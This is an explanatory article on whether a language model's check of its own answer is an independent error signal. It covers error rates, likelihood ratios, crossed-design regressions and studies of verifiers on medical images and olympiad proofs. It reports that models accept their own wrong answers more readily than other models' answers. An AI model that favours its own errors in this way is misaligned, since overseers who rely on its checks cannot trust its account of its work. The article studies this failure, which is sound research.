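# Does a language model's check of its own answer give an independent error signal?

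## What would make a model's check of its own answer independent?

In self-verification, a user or a program shows a language model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. Developers use the verdict to hold back doubtful answers or send them back for another attempt, and some use it to choose training data for the next model. These uses work only if the check catches mistakes that the first attempt let through. The check may miss them because the same model produced the answer. A model that learned the wrong date for a battle during training may well accept that date when it checks its answer.

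The *generator* produces an answer to a question. The *verifier* receives the question and a proposed answer, the *candidate*, and judges it correct or incorrect. In self-verification, one model with one set of weights (the numbers it learned in training) plays both roles. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the two roles as separate functions, so any model can fill either one and self-verification is a special case.

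The answer has to stay fixed while the verifier judges it. If the model can rewrite the answer as it checks, a change in accuracy reflects both its ability to notice a mistake and its ability to repair it. For this reason, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) froze each answer in *Verification Mirage*, a study of models that answer questions about medical images. They then gave the answer to the verifier in a *fresh context*, a new conversation without the exchange that produced it. The verifier never saw the reference answer, which was used only for scoring.

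### Four outcomes and two error rates

A candidate answer is right or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. It then checks all 1,000 answers, accepting 80% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 480 | 120 | 600 |
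| Wrong answers | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The *false acceptance rate*, often called the false positive rate (FPR) in papers, is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier calls correct, here 280 of 400, or 70%. The *false rejection rate*, or false negative rate (FNR), is the share of correct candidates that the verifier calls wrong, here 120 of 600, or 20%.

Of the 760 accepted answers, 480 are right, which is 63%, about three percentage points more than the 60% with no check. Lu and colleagues call this difference the *verifier gain*. The measure describes a generator that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In the long run, its accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are right.

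Plain accuracy would not show how weak this check is. The verifier is correct on 600 of the 1,000 answers (480 acceptances and 120 rejections), or 60%, but a verifier that accepted every answer would also score 60%. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging the acceptance rate on right answers and the rejection rate on wrong ones. Here it is (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%, where 50% means the verifier does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures checking competence this way, so a checker that always answers "invalid" scores exactly 50%.

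### What a verdict does to the odds

Doctors use *likelihood ratios* to interpret diagnostic tests, and the same method works for a model's verdict on its own answer. The odds that an answer is right are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, here 600/400, or 1.5. A verdict multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that verdict on a right answer divided by its chance on a wrong answer.

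For an acceptance, the ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.71, the 63% found above. For a rejection, it is 20/30, or about 0.67, which lowers the odds from 1.5 to 1.0. A rejected answer is still right half the time, so a system that discards rejected answers loses 120 right answers to remove 120 wrong ones. The medical overview *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives an example of a test with ratios of 10.3 for a positive result and 0.3 for a negative one. An acceptance with a ratio of 10.3 would have raised the probability that the answer was right from 60% to 94%.

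Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the same rule for any system in which one part proposes answers and another accepts or rejects them. If the ratio is 1, acceptance doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. The rule also shows that a high false acceptance rate limits how much a verifier can help, even if it accepts every right answer. If the verifier in the example did so but still accepted 70% of wrong answers, its ratio would be 100/70, or 1.43, and 68% of the accepted answers would be right.

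### Independent of what?

For a check to be independent, the verifier's failures should be independent of the generator's. When the check tends to fail where the answer failed, the two have *error coupling*. The verdict itself must still depend statistically on whether the answer is correct, because otherwise its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would be worthless.

Aksu's rule makes an assumption of this kind, that the verifier's errors are independent of the generator's "given correctness". Among wrong answers, for example, the source of the mistake should not affect how likely the verifier is to catch it. If so, a verifier that catches 30% of wrong answers should catch about 30% of those caused by a misread diagram and about 30% of those caused by an arithmetic slip.

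Tests that share a source of error are not independent. *Latent Class Analysis* gives the example of tests for schistosomiasis, an infection with parasitic worms that can cause blood in the urine. People who have blood in their urine for another reason may test falsely positive on several of these tests, because the tests rest on a comparable biological principle. A second positive result then looks like confirmation, even though it has the same cause as the first. Independence is more plausible for tests that rest on different scientific grounds. When a language model checks its own answer, the shared cause could be a falsehood in the training data or a misreading of an image that affects both the answer and the check.

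A check can be useless even if its errors are independent of the generator's. For example, a verifier that flips a coin errs on half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so its errors are unrelated to the generator's. A verifier that accepts everything is the opposite case, because it errs on exactly the answers the generator got wrong. A useful check has to track correctness, and its errors should not be concentrated on the generator's mistakes.

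Coupling also does not invalidate the calculation for a single verdict, provided the verifier's error rates are measured on the generator's own answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), a theoretical paper on systems that run several checks in a row, requires testing on the generator's own errors, not synthetic errors or those of a third party. Suppose a developer tests the verifier on other models' mistakes and finds a false acceptance rate of 20%. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance would then seem to be 4, and the developer would expect 86% of accepted answers to be right. If the false acceptance rate on the generator's own mistakes is 70%, only 63% of accepted answers are right.

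### Three questions that need different measurements

People who say that a model's check "is not independent" may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The verifier fails more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right.
2. The verifier accepts its own errors more readily than other models' errors.
3. Repeated verdicts on the same error fail together.

The verifier in the example accepts 70% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so it fails more often on wrong answers. Leniency alone could produce this pattern, since the verifier might accept 70% of wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. Jin and colleagues first report how often their six models accept wrong answers, then separately test whether the models favour their own answers.

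Testing whether a verifier favours its own errors requires wrong answers from several models, with each verifier judging all of them. Even then, a direct comparison can mislead, because some models make more convincing mistakes than others. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators and found that weak generators' errors are easier to catch, since they include surface faults such as self-contradictions. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own responses. Favouritism could explain this, but some of the difficulty may be that Gemini's errors are hard for any model to spot, since all three models compared (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) found errors easier to spot in the responses of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

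Suppose model A accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and 40% of model B's. If B also accepts 60% of A's wrong answers and 40% of its own, A's errors are just more persuasive. If B instead accepts 40% of A's and 60% of its own, each model accepts more of its own errors than of the other's. The *own-error excess* is the extra acceptance of a model's own errors that remains after allowing for each verifier's leniency and for how convincing each generator's errors are. Jin and colleagues found such an excess in all six of their models and report it as odds ratios.

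Suppose the verifier in the example checks every answer twice. If each wrong answer has an independent 70% chance of being accepted each time, 49% of them, or 196 of the 400, pass both checks. If the verifier always accepts the same 280 and rejects the other 120, the second check removes no more wrong answers. The acceptance rate on a single check is 70% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking the same answers more than once.

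Han describes the range between these extremes by giving each wrong answer its own probability α of acceptance. With ᾱ as the average of α over all wrong answers, the *verdict correlation* is

ρ_v = Var(α) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)).

It is 0 when all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance, and 1 when the verifier always accepts some wrong answers and never accepts the others. Two verdicts per wrong answer are enough to estimate it. Similarly, a doctor may repeat a medical test many times because a single positive result is only weak evidence of disease. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repetition eventually gives an accurate diagnosis, but only if the results are independent of each other given the patient's true state.

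Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, if every model mistakes the same wrong answers for correct ones, repeated checks will miss the same errors even if no model favours its own.

### When checking is easier than answering

The main reason to hope that a model can catch its own mistakes is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Solving x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 takes some work, such as factoring. Checking the candidate x = 4 takes one substitution: 64 − 96 + 44 − 6 = 6, which is not zero, so the candidate is wrong. The same model can catch a factoring mistake this way. Substitution doesn't repeat the factoring, so the mistake has no particular reason to recur.

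Tasks differ greatly in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of Sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

The advantage disappears when the check needs the same perception or knowledge as the answer. If a model has placed a shadow on the wrong side of a chest X-ray, the only way to check is to look at the X-ray again. Jin and colleagues argue that in such cases the check becomes a second attempt at nearly the same problem, except that the model can now see a plausible answer.

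Early results suggested that models also gain little from checking their own factual recall. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models filter their own answers to trivia questions and measured how much accuracy improved. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering added less than one percentage point. They argued that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so checking adds nothing.

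During training, a model can pass through a stage where it recognises correct answers that it cannot yet produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found this in eight open models trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested throughout training. The gap usually closed with more exposure to the facts, and with too little data neither ability appeared. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same stages on real data, from share prices to lottery numbers.

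That finding should apply only partly to self-checks, because the experimenters supplied the wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". In a self-check, the model has produced the wrong answer itself, so the answer is likely to be plausible, like "London".

Even an easy check doesn't help a model that cannot carry it out. Song and colleagues also tested models on four-by-four Sudoku. Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 9% to about 26%, while the smaller ones gained almost nothing.

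### Early results

Early results were mixed. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models of up to 52 billion parameters to answer questions and then give the probability that a given answer was true. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The paper also noted that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible, and that smaller models' answers were easier to sort into right and wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, got a much worse result when they told models to review their answers and try again without outside help. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. They also showed that earlier reports of success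 had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

Those models are long out of date, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues, treats such failures as specific to particular models, prompts and tasks rather than as a universal inability. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training in verification.

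How much a self-check helps still depends on the type of question. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether a self-check separates right from wrong answers better than the probability the model had already assigned to its answer. It scored each method by the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the self-check raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same model's score rose only from 0.59 to 0.67. The score of TinyLlama, the smallest model in the study, fell from 0.56 to 0.36 on TruthfulQA, which means its self-check ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

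## How often do models accept their own wrong answers?

The rate depends heavily on the model and the task. When six small models checked their own answers about medical images, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. On olympiad mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only about 21% of the wrong steps in proofs written by them and another leading model. There is less evidence on models released in 2026, and most of it measures accuracy after the check rather than how often the models accept wrong answers.

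### An audit on medical images

The 71% comes from Jin and colleagues, who froze each model's answers and had the same model judge them in a fresh context. They tested six small vision-language models, which take images as well as text and have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. All six were released between 2024 and 2026, and anyone can download their weights. Three of them (MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision) specialise in medicine.

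The questions came from five datasets of medical images, including radiology scans and pathology slides. Some were only about the type of scan, while others required choosing between possible diagnoses. The verification prompt called the answer a "proposed answer" and did not mention who had written it. The model had to judge the answer correct or incorrect, give a confidence score and briefly justify its verdict.

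On average across 30 settings (six models on five datasets), the verifiers gave the wrong verdict 48.5% of the time and accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. The false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 settings.

| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 3% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 7% | 53% |
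| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 17% | 53% |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 20% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 30% | 57% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 36% | 59% |
| Average | 71% | 19% | 55% |

The paper gives the first and last columns, which together determine the middle one. The 71.0% average in its text matches the mean of the six model rates above, but a second table, arranged by dataset, averages 72.9%. The two means should agree because both tables cover the same 30 settings, and the paper does not explain the difference. The calculations below use 71.0%.

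The false acceptance rate varies by a factor of two between the models, while balanced accuracy stays between 53% and 59%. So the models differ much more in how readily they accept an answer than in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Phi-4 accepts the fewest wrong answers, but it also rejects more than a third of the right ones.

On average, the verifiers accept 81% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, which is close to the invented example in the previous section. An acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. In a sample of 6,000 of the answers, 41% were right, and an acceptance raises that chance to about 45%. A verifier that rejected every answer would have made fewer mistakes than the real verifiers did, because it would have been wrong only on the 41% that were right.

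Jin and colleagues sorted the questions into seven types, including counting and measuring, locating things in the image, and diagnosing disease. False acceptance rates overlapped heavily between the types, and no type had a reliably low rate.

### Were the wrong answers really wrong?

A reliable false acceptance rate depends on accurate labels. If the scoring marks a right answer as wrong, a verifier that accepts it appears to have made a mistake. Exact text matching would often mislabel right answers this way, because a medical finding can have several names.

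Jin and colleagues therefore used a language model to compare each answer with the dataset's reference answer after all the verdicts were final. They gave this judge the question and the two answers, but not the image, the verdict or the answering model's name. They told it to accept clear synonyms and give no partial credit.

A human expert who could not see the judge's labels then marked 100 of the answers, 20 from each dataset, and agreed with the judge on 98. In a separate test, a second automatic scoring of 1,503 answers labeled "wrong" changed only five of the labels.

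Mislabelling on this scale cannot explain the result. Even if one in ten of the "wrong" answers were actually right, and the verifiers accepted those at their usual rate of 81%, they would still have accepted about 70% of the answers that were wrong. But the human expert used the same reference answers as the judge, so this test would not reveal mistakes in the datasets.

### Medical and general images

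Jin and colleagues also ran five models on samples from two medical and two general image benchmarks. All five accepted wrong answers at a higher rate on the medical benchmarks, by 22 to 34 percentage points.

The paper presents this gap as a reason to study medical images but warns against attributing it to medical content. The benchmarks may also differ in difficulty, answer format and how plausible the models' mistakes are. Showing that the medical content itself matters would require general questions that match the medical ones in all three respects.

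The gap suggests that 71% is higher than is typical for image questions. Jin and colleagues chose medical images partly because false acceptance is so common there.

### Olympiad proofs

The best evidence on stronger models comes from mathematics. For *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025, wrote step-by-step proofs for 80 recent olympiad problems, without access to web search or code. Human experts, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 proofs. They found 780 wrong steps, counting any step that contained a mistake, lacked proper justification or built on an earlier wrong step.

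The same three models and 26 others then judged every step. A verifier counts as accepting a whole proof if it found no wrong step.

| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 9% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% | 41% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 80% | 2% |

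These rates combine results for proofs written by all three models, so they only partly describe self-checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching its own errors, so it must have accepted more than 21% of them. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch, so it must have accepted fewer than 56% of its own. GPT-5 had more trouble catching Gemini's errors than its own.

GPT-5 accepted only 6% of the flawed proofs, but a rejection counted as correct even if the model objected to the wrong step. When the models had to name the first wrong step, GPT-5 found it in 63% of flawed proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 26%.

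Weaker verifiers failed mostly by accepting nearly everything, as GPT-4.1 did. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human markers rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

More reasoning improved the checks. The paper scores a model by the harmonic mean of how often it accepts right steps and how often it rejects wrong ones, so the score is low if either rate is low. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the score rose from 61 to 75 when its reasoning effort went from low to high.

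*Hard2Verify* also compares how well three models check their own proofs with how well they write them. On most problems, the share of steps each model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The paper presents this as grounds for optimism about checking. But a verifier that accepted every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as the model had written correctly, so a higher share shows that the check has some value, but not that it catches most errors.

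GPT-5 is far more capable than the six models in the medical audit, and the two studies differ in almost every other respect. Its lower false acceptance rate therefore does not show that text is easier to check than images.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

As a model improves, it gets better at both generating and checking answers. Better checking should lower its false acceptance rate on a fixed set of errors. But better generation also changes which errors the model makes, and those that remain may be harder to catch.

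*Variation in Verification* separates these effects by pairing verifiers with different generators. It covers GPT-4o and 14 open models from 2024 and 2025, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' errors did not simply come from harder problems.

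To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search almost 99,000 wrong answers for obvious faults: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These faults were rarer in answers from stronger generators. A strong model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves no contradiction for the verifier to detect.

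Faulty reference answers could add to the effect. If the reference is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error, and a good verifier will accept it. This would happen more often with strong generators because they answer more of these questions correctly.

Two Qwen3 models also caught fewer errors from stronger generators, even though they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

Difficult problems mainly led verifiers to reject right answers rather than accept wrong ones. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the candidate, so if they make a mistake, they may reject a candidate that is right. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections involved such a mistake. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often models without extended reasoning accepted wrong answers.

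These patterns affect how much a check can improve accuracy. Filtering with GPT-4o as the verifier narrowed the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points on fairly easy mathematics problems. The smaller model gained more because its errors were easier to catch. For strong generators, filtering added at most about 10 points at any level of difficulty.

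A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will accept fewer of its own errors. The model may be better at spotting its predecessor's mistakes and still miss most of its own.

### Does the check add to what the model already knew?

A self-check requires an extra call to the model, so it should provide information that the first call did not. The first call already gives a rough measure of confidence through the probabilities the model assigns to each token in its answer.

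Phalod compared self-checks with two such measures on multiple-choice questions. The first, used as the baseline in the previous section, is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The second is the sum of the log-probabilities, which gives the log-probability of the whole answer. The sum takes just as little computation and was a much stronger baseline.

On ARC-Challenge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's self-check did better than the whole-answer probability, scoring 0.89 against 0.75. On TruthfulQA, the probability did better, scoring 0.74 against 0.67 for the self-check.

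The difference matters for a system that answers only when it is confident enough. On ARC-Challenge, with a limit of 10% wrong answers, the Qwen model can answer 46% of the questions using the self-check and 33% using the whole-answer probability. On TruthfulQA, even with a limit of 20%, it can answer only about 1% of the questions using the self-check, compared with 35% using the probability. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods sometimes choose different answers to the same question.

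The wording of the check also affected scores on TruthfulQA. A smaller Qwen model scored 0.55 with the standard prompt and 0.62 with one that described the task as an audit.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning is unreliable but still miss a false answer that is fluent. The two tests differ in too many ways to establish this, but it would explain why the self-check did worst on TruthfulQA's misconceptions.

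The five models in the study date from 2023 to early 2025. Phalod measured each self-check by the probability the model gave to "True" as the next word, so the models could not reason before answering. That may have hurt the performance of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which learned from a model that reasons at length. Its self-check did worse than the average log-probability on both tests.

### Models released in 2026

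The medical audit includes one clear false acceptance rate for a model from 2026, the 87% for Gemma-4-E4B. Kim, in *SIEVE*, tested larger versions too, with six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models of 2 to 31 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Kim compared four conditions:

- no check
- a plain self-check
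- a check with separate roles for answering and verifying
- a check by a more capable outside model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview

The plain self-check did not improve any of the six models on GSM8K. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points, while the drops for two larger models were small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy can fall only if the check turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, so false rejection must have caused much of the decline. On HumanEval, the Gemma models seemed to improve, but these gains could also be due to chance, so the evidence on code is much weaker than the evidence on mathematics.

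The outside verifier was not reliable either. With the same prompt throughout, it rejected between 0% and 14.4% of correct GSM8K answers, depending on which model had written them, and accepted up to 89.5% of wrong answers from a Gemma model. These models probably get most grade-school problems right, so the 89.5% figure may be based on few wrong answers. Even so, the variation across models supports Han's requirement to test a verifier on the generator's own errors.

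*The Self-Verification Cliff* tested two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, on 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Each model made eight attempts at each problem and then had to pick the best one. GPT-5.4-mini got at least one attempt right on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right one on only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given, and Gemini-3.5-flash's choices achieved 43%.

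The stronger generator had the larger gap between how often it found a right answer and how often it picked one. This fits the finding that stronger models make errors that are less obvious, though two model families are too few to establish a trend. The figures also cannot be converted into false acceptance rates, because a model that has to pick one answer cannot reject all eight.

Neither study covers the largest models of 2026, or models with special training in checking their own answers.

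## How can a mixed-effects logistic model estimate the coupling?

To test whether a verifier favours its own errors, researchers have to compare verdicts that also differ in other ways, such as how lenient the verifier is and how hard the question was. Logistic regression can separate these influences by estimating how the odds of a yes/no outcome change with one factor while the others stay the same. The result is an *odds ratio*, the odds in one condition divided by the odds in the other, where 1 means no difference.

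A *mixed-effects logistic model* is a logistic regression that also allows for random variation between groups, such as questions. Verdicts on the same question tend to be similar, because some questions lead to mistakes that almost any verifier would accept. An ordinary regression would treat these verdicts as independent and so overstate the certainty of its results.

### Why an odds ratio of 56 does not establish coupling

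The simplest regression predicts whether the verdict is mistaken from whether the candidate is wrong:

verifier error ~ candidate is wrong

Jin and colleagues found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56.2 times as high for wrong candidates as for right ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.1 to 61.9. This looks like strong evidence that the check fails where the answer failed. But these mistakes are just the verifier's false acceptances and false rejections, so the odds ratio only compares the two error rates:

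odds ratio = [FPR / (1 − FPR)] ÷ [FNR / (1 − FNR)]

Suppose a verifier accepts 88% of answers at random. Its false acceptance rate is 88% and its false rejection rate is 12%, so the odds ratio is (0.88/0.12)², or about 54. This is almost the same as the real verifiers' odds ratio, even though its decisions are unrelated to the generator's errors. If it accepted half of answers instead, the odds ratio would be 1.

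Logarithms show why. The log-odds of a probability p are logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the formula above becomes

ln(odds ratio) = logit(FPR) + logit(1 − FNR).

The right-hand side adds the log-odds of accepting a wrong answer to the log-odds of accepting a right one. A verifier can raise this sum just by accepting more answers of both kinds. Its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones depends on the difference between the two terms, which doesn't appear in the formula.

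Leniency strongly affects the odds ratio. The error rates in the previous section give an odds ratio of about 1.5 for Phi-4 and about 400 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, which is far more lenient but has a similar balanced accuracy.

An earlier version of the paper, with older Qwen and Gemma models, reported a similar odds ratio of 57.4 and concluded that self-checks inherit the generator's blind spots. Its estimates fit a simpler explanation, that the verifier accepts most answers whether they are right or wrong. For a typical model, dataset and type of question, the estimates imply that it accepts 89% of right answers and 87% of wrong ones.

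The differences between models support the same conclusion. That regression gave each model its own baseline (the log-odds of a mistake when the candidate is right) and its own jump (the increase in those log-odds when the candidate is wrong). If each model accepted answers at random at its own fixed rate, the baselines and jumps would have a correlation of −1, and the standard deviation of the jumps would be twice that of the baselines. The estimated correlation was −0.97, and the estimated ratio of standard deviations was 1.76. Most of the variation in "coupling" between models therefore came from differences in leniency.

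The current version presents 56.2 as a measure of how strongly the verifiers' mistakes are skewed towards acceptance, and no longer as evidence of a link between the two sets of errors. It tests for that link separately.

### Comparing verifiers on the same wrong answers

The separate test uses a *crossed design*, in which every model judges every model's wrong answers. Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions and gave each answer to all six models without saying which model wrote it. This produced 122,364 verdicts. Each answer received one verdict from the model that wrote it and five from the others.

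A common problem in studies of self-preference is that a model that prefers good answers will tend to prefer its own if they are better. The crossed design avoids this by using only wrong answers, although some are still more convincing than others. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the problem by having people rate the answers too. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored their own and each other's answers, and a regression estimated how much higher a judge scored its own answers than equally good answers from other models.

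Jin and colleagues fitted this regression, written in the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical language R:

```r
accept ~ verifier + generator + dataset + verifier:self +
  (1 | question) + (1 | input) + (1 | question:verifier)
```

The variable `self` is 1 if the verifier wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. Written as an equation, the log-odds that verifier v accepts input i, an answer by generator g to question q in dataset d, are

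logit P(accept) = μ + a_v + b_g + c_d + s_v · self + u_q + w_i + t_qv.

Here μ is the baseline, and the other terms adjust it:

| Term | What it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Verifier, a_v | Some verifiers accept more wrong answers, whoever wrote them |
| Generator, b_g | Some models make errors that are more convincing to all verifiers |
| Dataset, c_d | Verifiers accept more wrong answers in some datasets |
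| Verifier and self, s_v | Each verifier's extra acceptance of its own errors |
| Question, u_q | Some questions attract convincing wrong answers |
| Input, w_i | Some individual answers are more convincing than others |
| Question and verifier, t_qv | A verifier may be unusually lenient or strict on a particular question |

Each model's own-error odds ratio is e raised to the power s_v. The paper doesn't define "input", but it most likely means the exact question and answer that the verifier saw, and the table uses that meaning.

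The last three terms are *random intercepts*. Each question, for example, gets its own shift, and the regression assumes that these shifts are normally distributed around zero. Researchers use random terms when they want to generalise beyond the items they tested. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a psychological study of reasoning, gives the example of research on syllogisms, which aims to learn about syllogisms in general rather than the few in the experiment.

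*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used a similar regression to study how well language models' mathematical ability carries over between languages. It included a term for each pairing of model and language, which captures what remains after allowing for the model's strength and the problem's difficulty. The question-and-verifier term similarly captures effects specific to each pairing of question and verifier. For example, a model that cannot detect a small fracture in an X-ray may accept any answer that misses it, and this term keeps the regression from treating that as general leniency.

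There are almost 28,000 pairings of question and verifier, far too many to estimate each one freely. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models across 54 languages, had a similar problem on a smaller scale, with hundreds of pairings. It also used random terms, which pull an estimate towards zero when little data supports it.

The question term also makes the comparison a paired one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a regression can lose the benefit of giving every model the same questions if it includes a term for groups of related questions but none for individual questions. In the crossed design, the question term lets the regression compare verdicts on the same question instead of comparing easy questions with hard ones.

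With only one verdict for each pairing of verifier and answer, the regression cannot tell whether a verifier has a particular tendency to accept that answer or accepted it by chance. *DEPART* left out its most detailed term for the same reason. Repeated verdicts on each pairing would separate the two possibilities and also give the verdict correlation.

The six own-error odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, so even for the least affected model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer more than doubled when the model had written it. These ratios are much better evidence of coupling than the 56.2, because leniency towards all answers cannot produce them. The estimates cover only wrong answers, so they don't show whether the models also favour their own right answers.

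### Why separate estimates need a third model

Two models are enough to estimate an average own-error effect, but not a separate effect for each. Suppose models A and B judge each other's errors and their own, with these invented results:

| | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by A | 80% | 60% |
| Accepted by B | 50% | 70% |

As odds, A's acceptance rates are 4 for its own errors and 1.5 for B's. B's are 2.33 for its own errors and 1 for A's. Multiplying the two odds for own errors and dividing by the other two gives

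(4 × 2.33) / (1.5 × 1) = 6.2.

Each verifier's leniency affects one number in the numerator and one in the denominator, so it cancels out. The persuasiveness of each model's errors cancels out in the same way. This leaves the product of the two own-error odds ratios, whose geometric mean is √6.2, or about 2.5.

The results don't show how to divide the 6.2 between the models, because that depends on whose errors are more convincing. Each of these explanations fits all four acceptance rates perfectly:

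| Odds of acceptance for B's errors relative to A's, apart from any self effect | A's own-error odds ratio | B's own-error odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2.3 times as high | 6.2 | 1 |
| 2.7 times lower | 1 | 6.2 |

A third model, C, can resolve this by judging the same errors. If C accepts 50% of A's errors and 70% of B's, B's errors are more convincing, with odds of acceptance 2.3 times as high, and only A favours its own errors. If C accepts 50% of both, A and B favour their own errors about equally.

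With K models, the design produces K² acceptance rates. The regression has 3K − 1 unknowns: a baseline, K − 1 differences between verifiers, K − 1 differences between generators and K own-error effects. Two models give too few rates, with four for five unknowns. Three models give nine rates for eight unknowns, and six give 36 for 17. The spare rates in a larger pool let researchers test the regression's assumptions, for example by looking for pairs of models that accept each other's errors unusually often.

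The third judge could also be a person. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for finding biases in models that grade other models. In one simulated example, a human expert and two automatic graders score answers from two models, and each automatic grader is based on one of those models. The expert wrote none of the answers, so their scores can help separate favouritism from real differences in quality.

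### From odds ratios to probabilities

An odds ratio of 8.53 means that a model's odds of accepting its own error are 8.53 times its odds of accepting a comparable error from another model. This does not make acceptance 8.53 times as frequent, because the change in probability depends on the baseline. If the model would accept the other model's error 50% of the time, its baseline odds are 1. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives odds of 8.53 for its own error, which is a probability of 8.53/9.53, or about 90%.

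The table applies this to the lowest and highest estimates from Jin and colleagues and to a value in between:

| Own-error odds ratio | From a 20% baseline | From a 50% baseline | From an 80% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.32 | 37% | 70% | 90% |
| 3.17 | 44% | 76% | 93% |
| 8.53 | 68% | 90% | 97% |

The same odds ratio raises the acceptance rate less when the verifier already accepts most answers. An odds ratio of 3.17 adds 13 percentage points to a baseline acceptance rate of 80%, compared with 26 points at a baseline of 50%.

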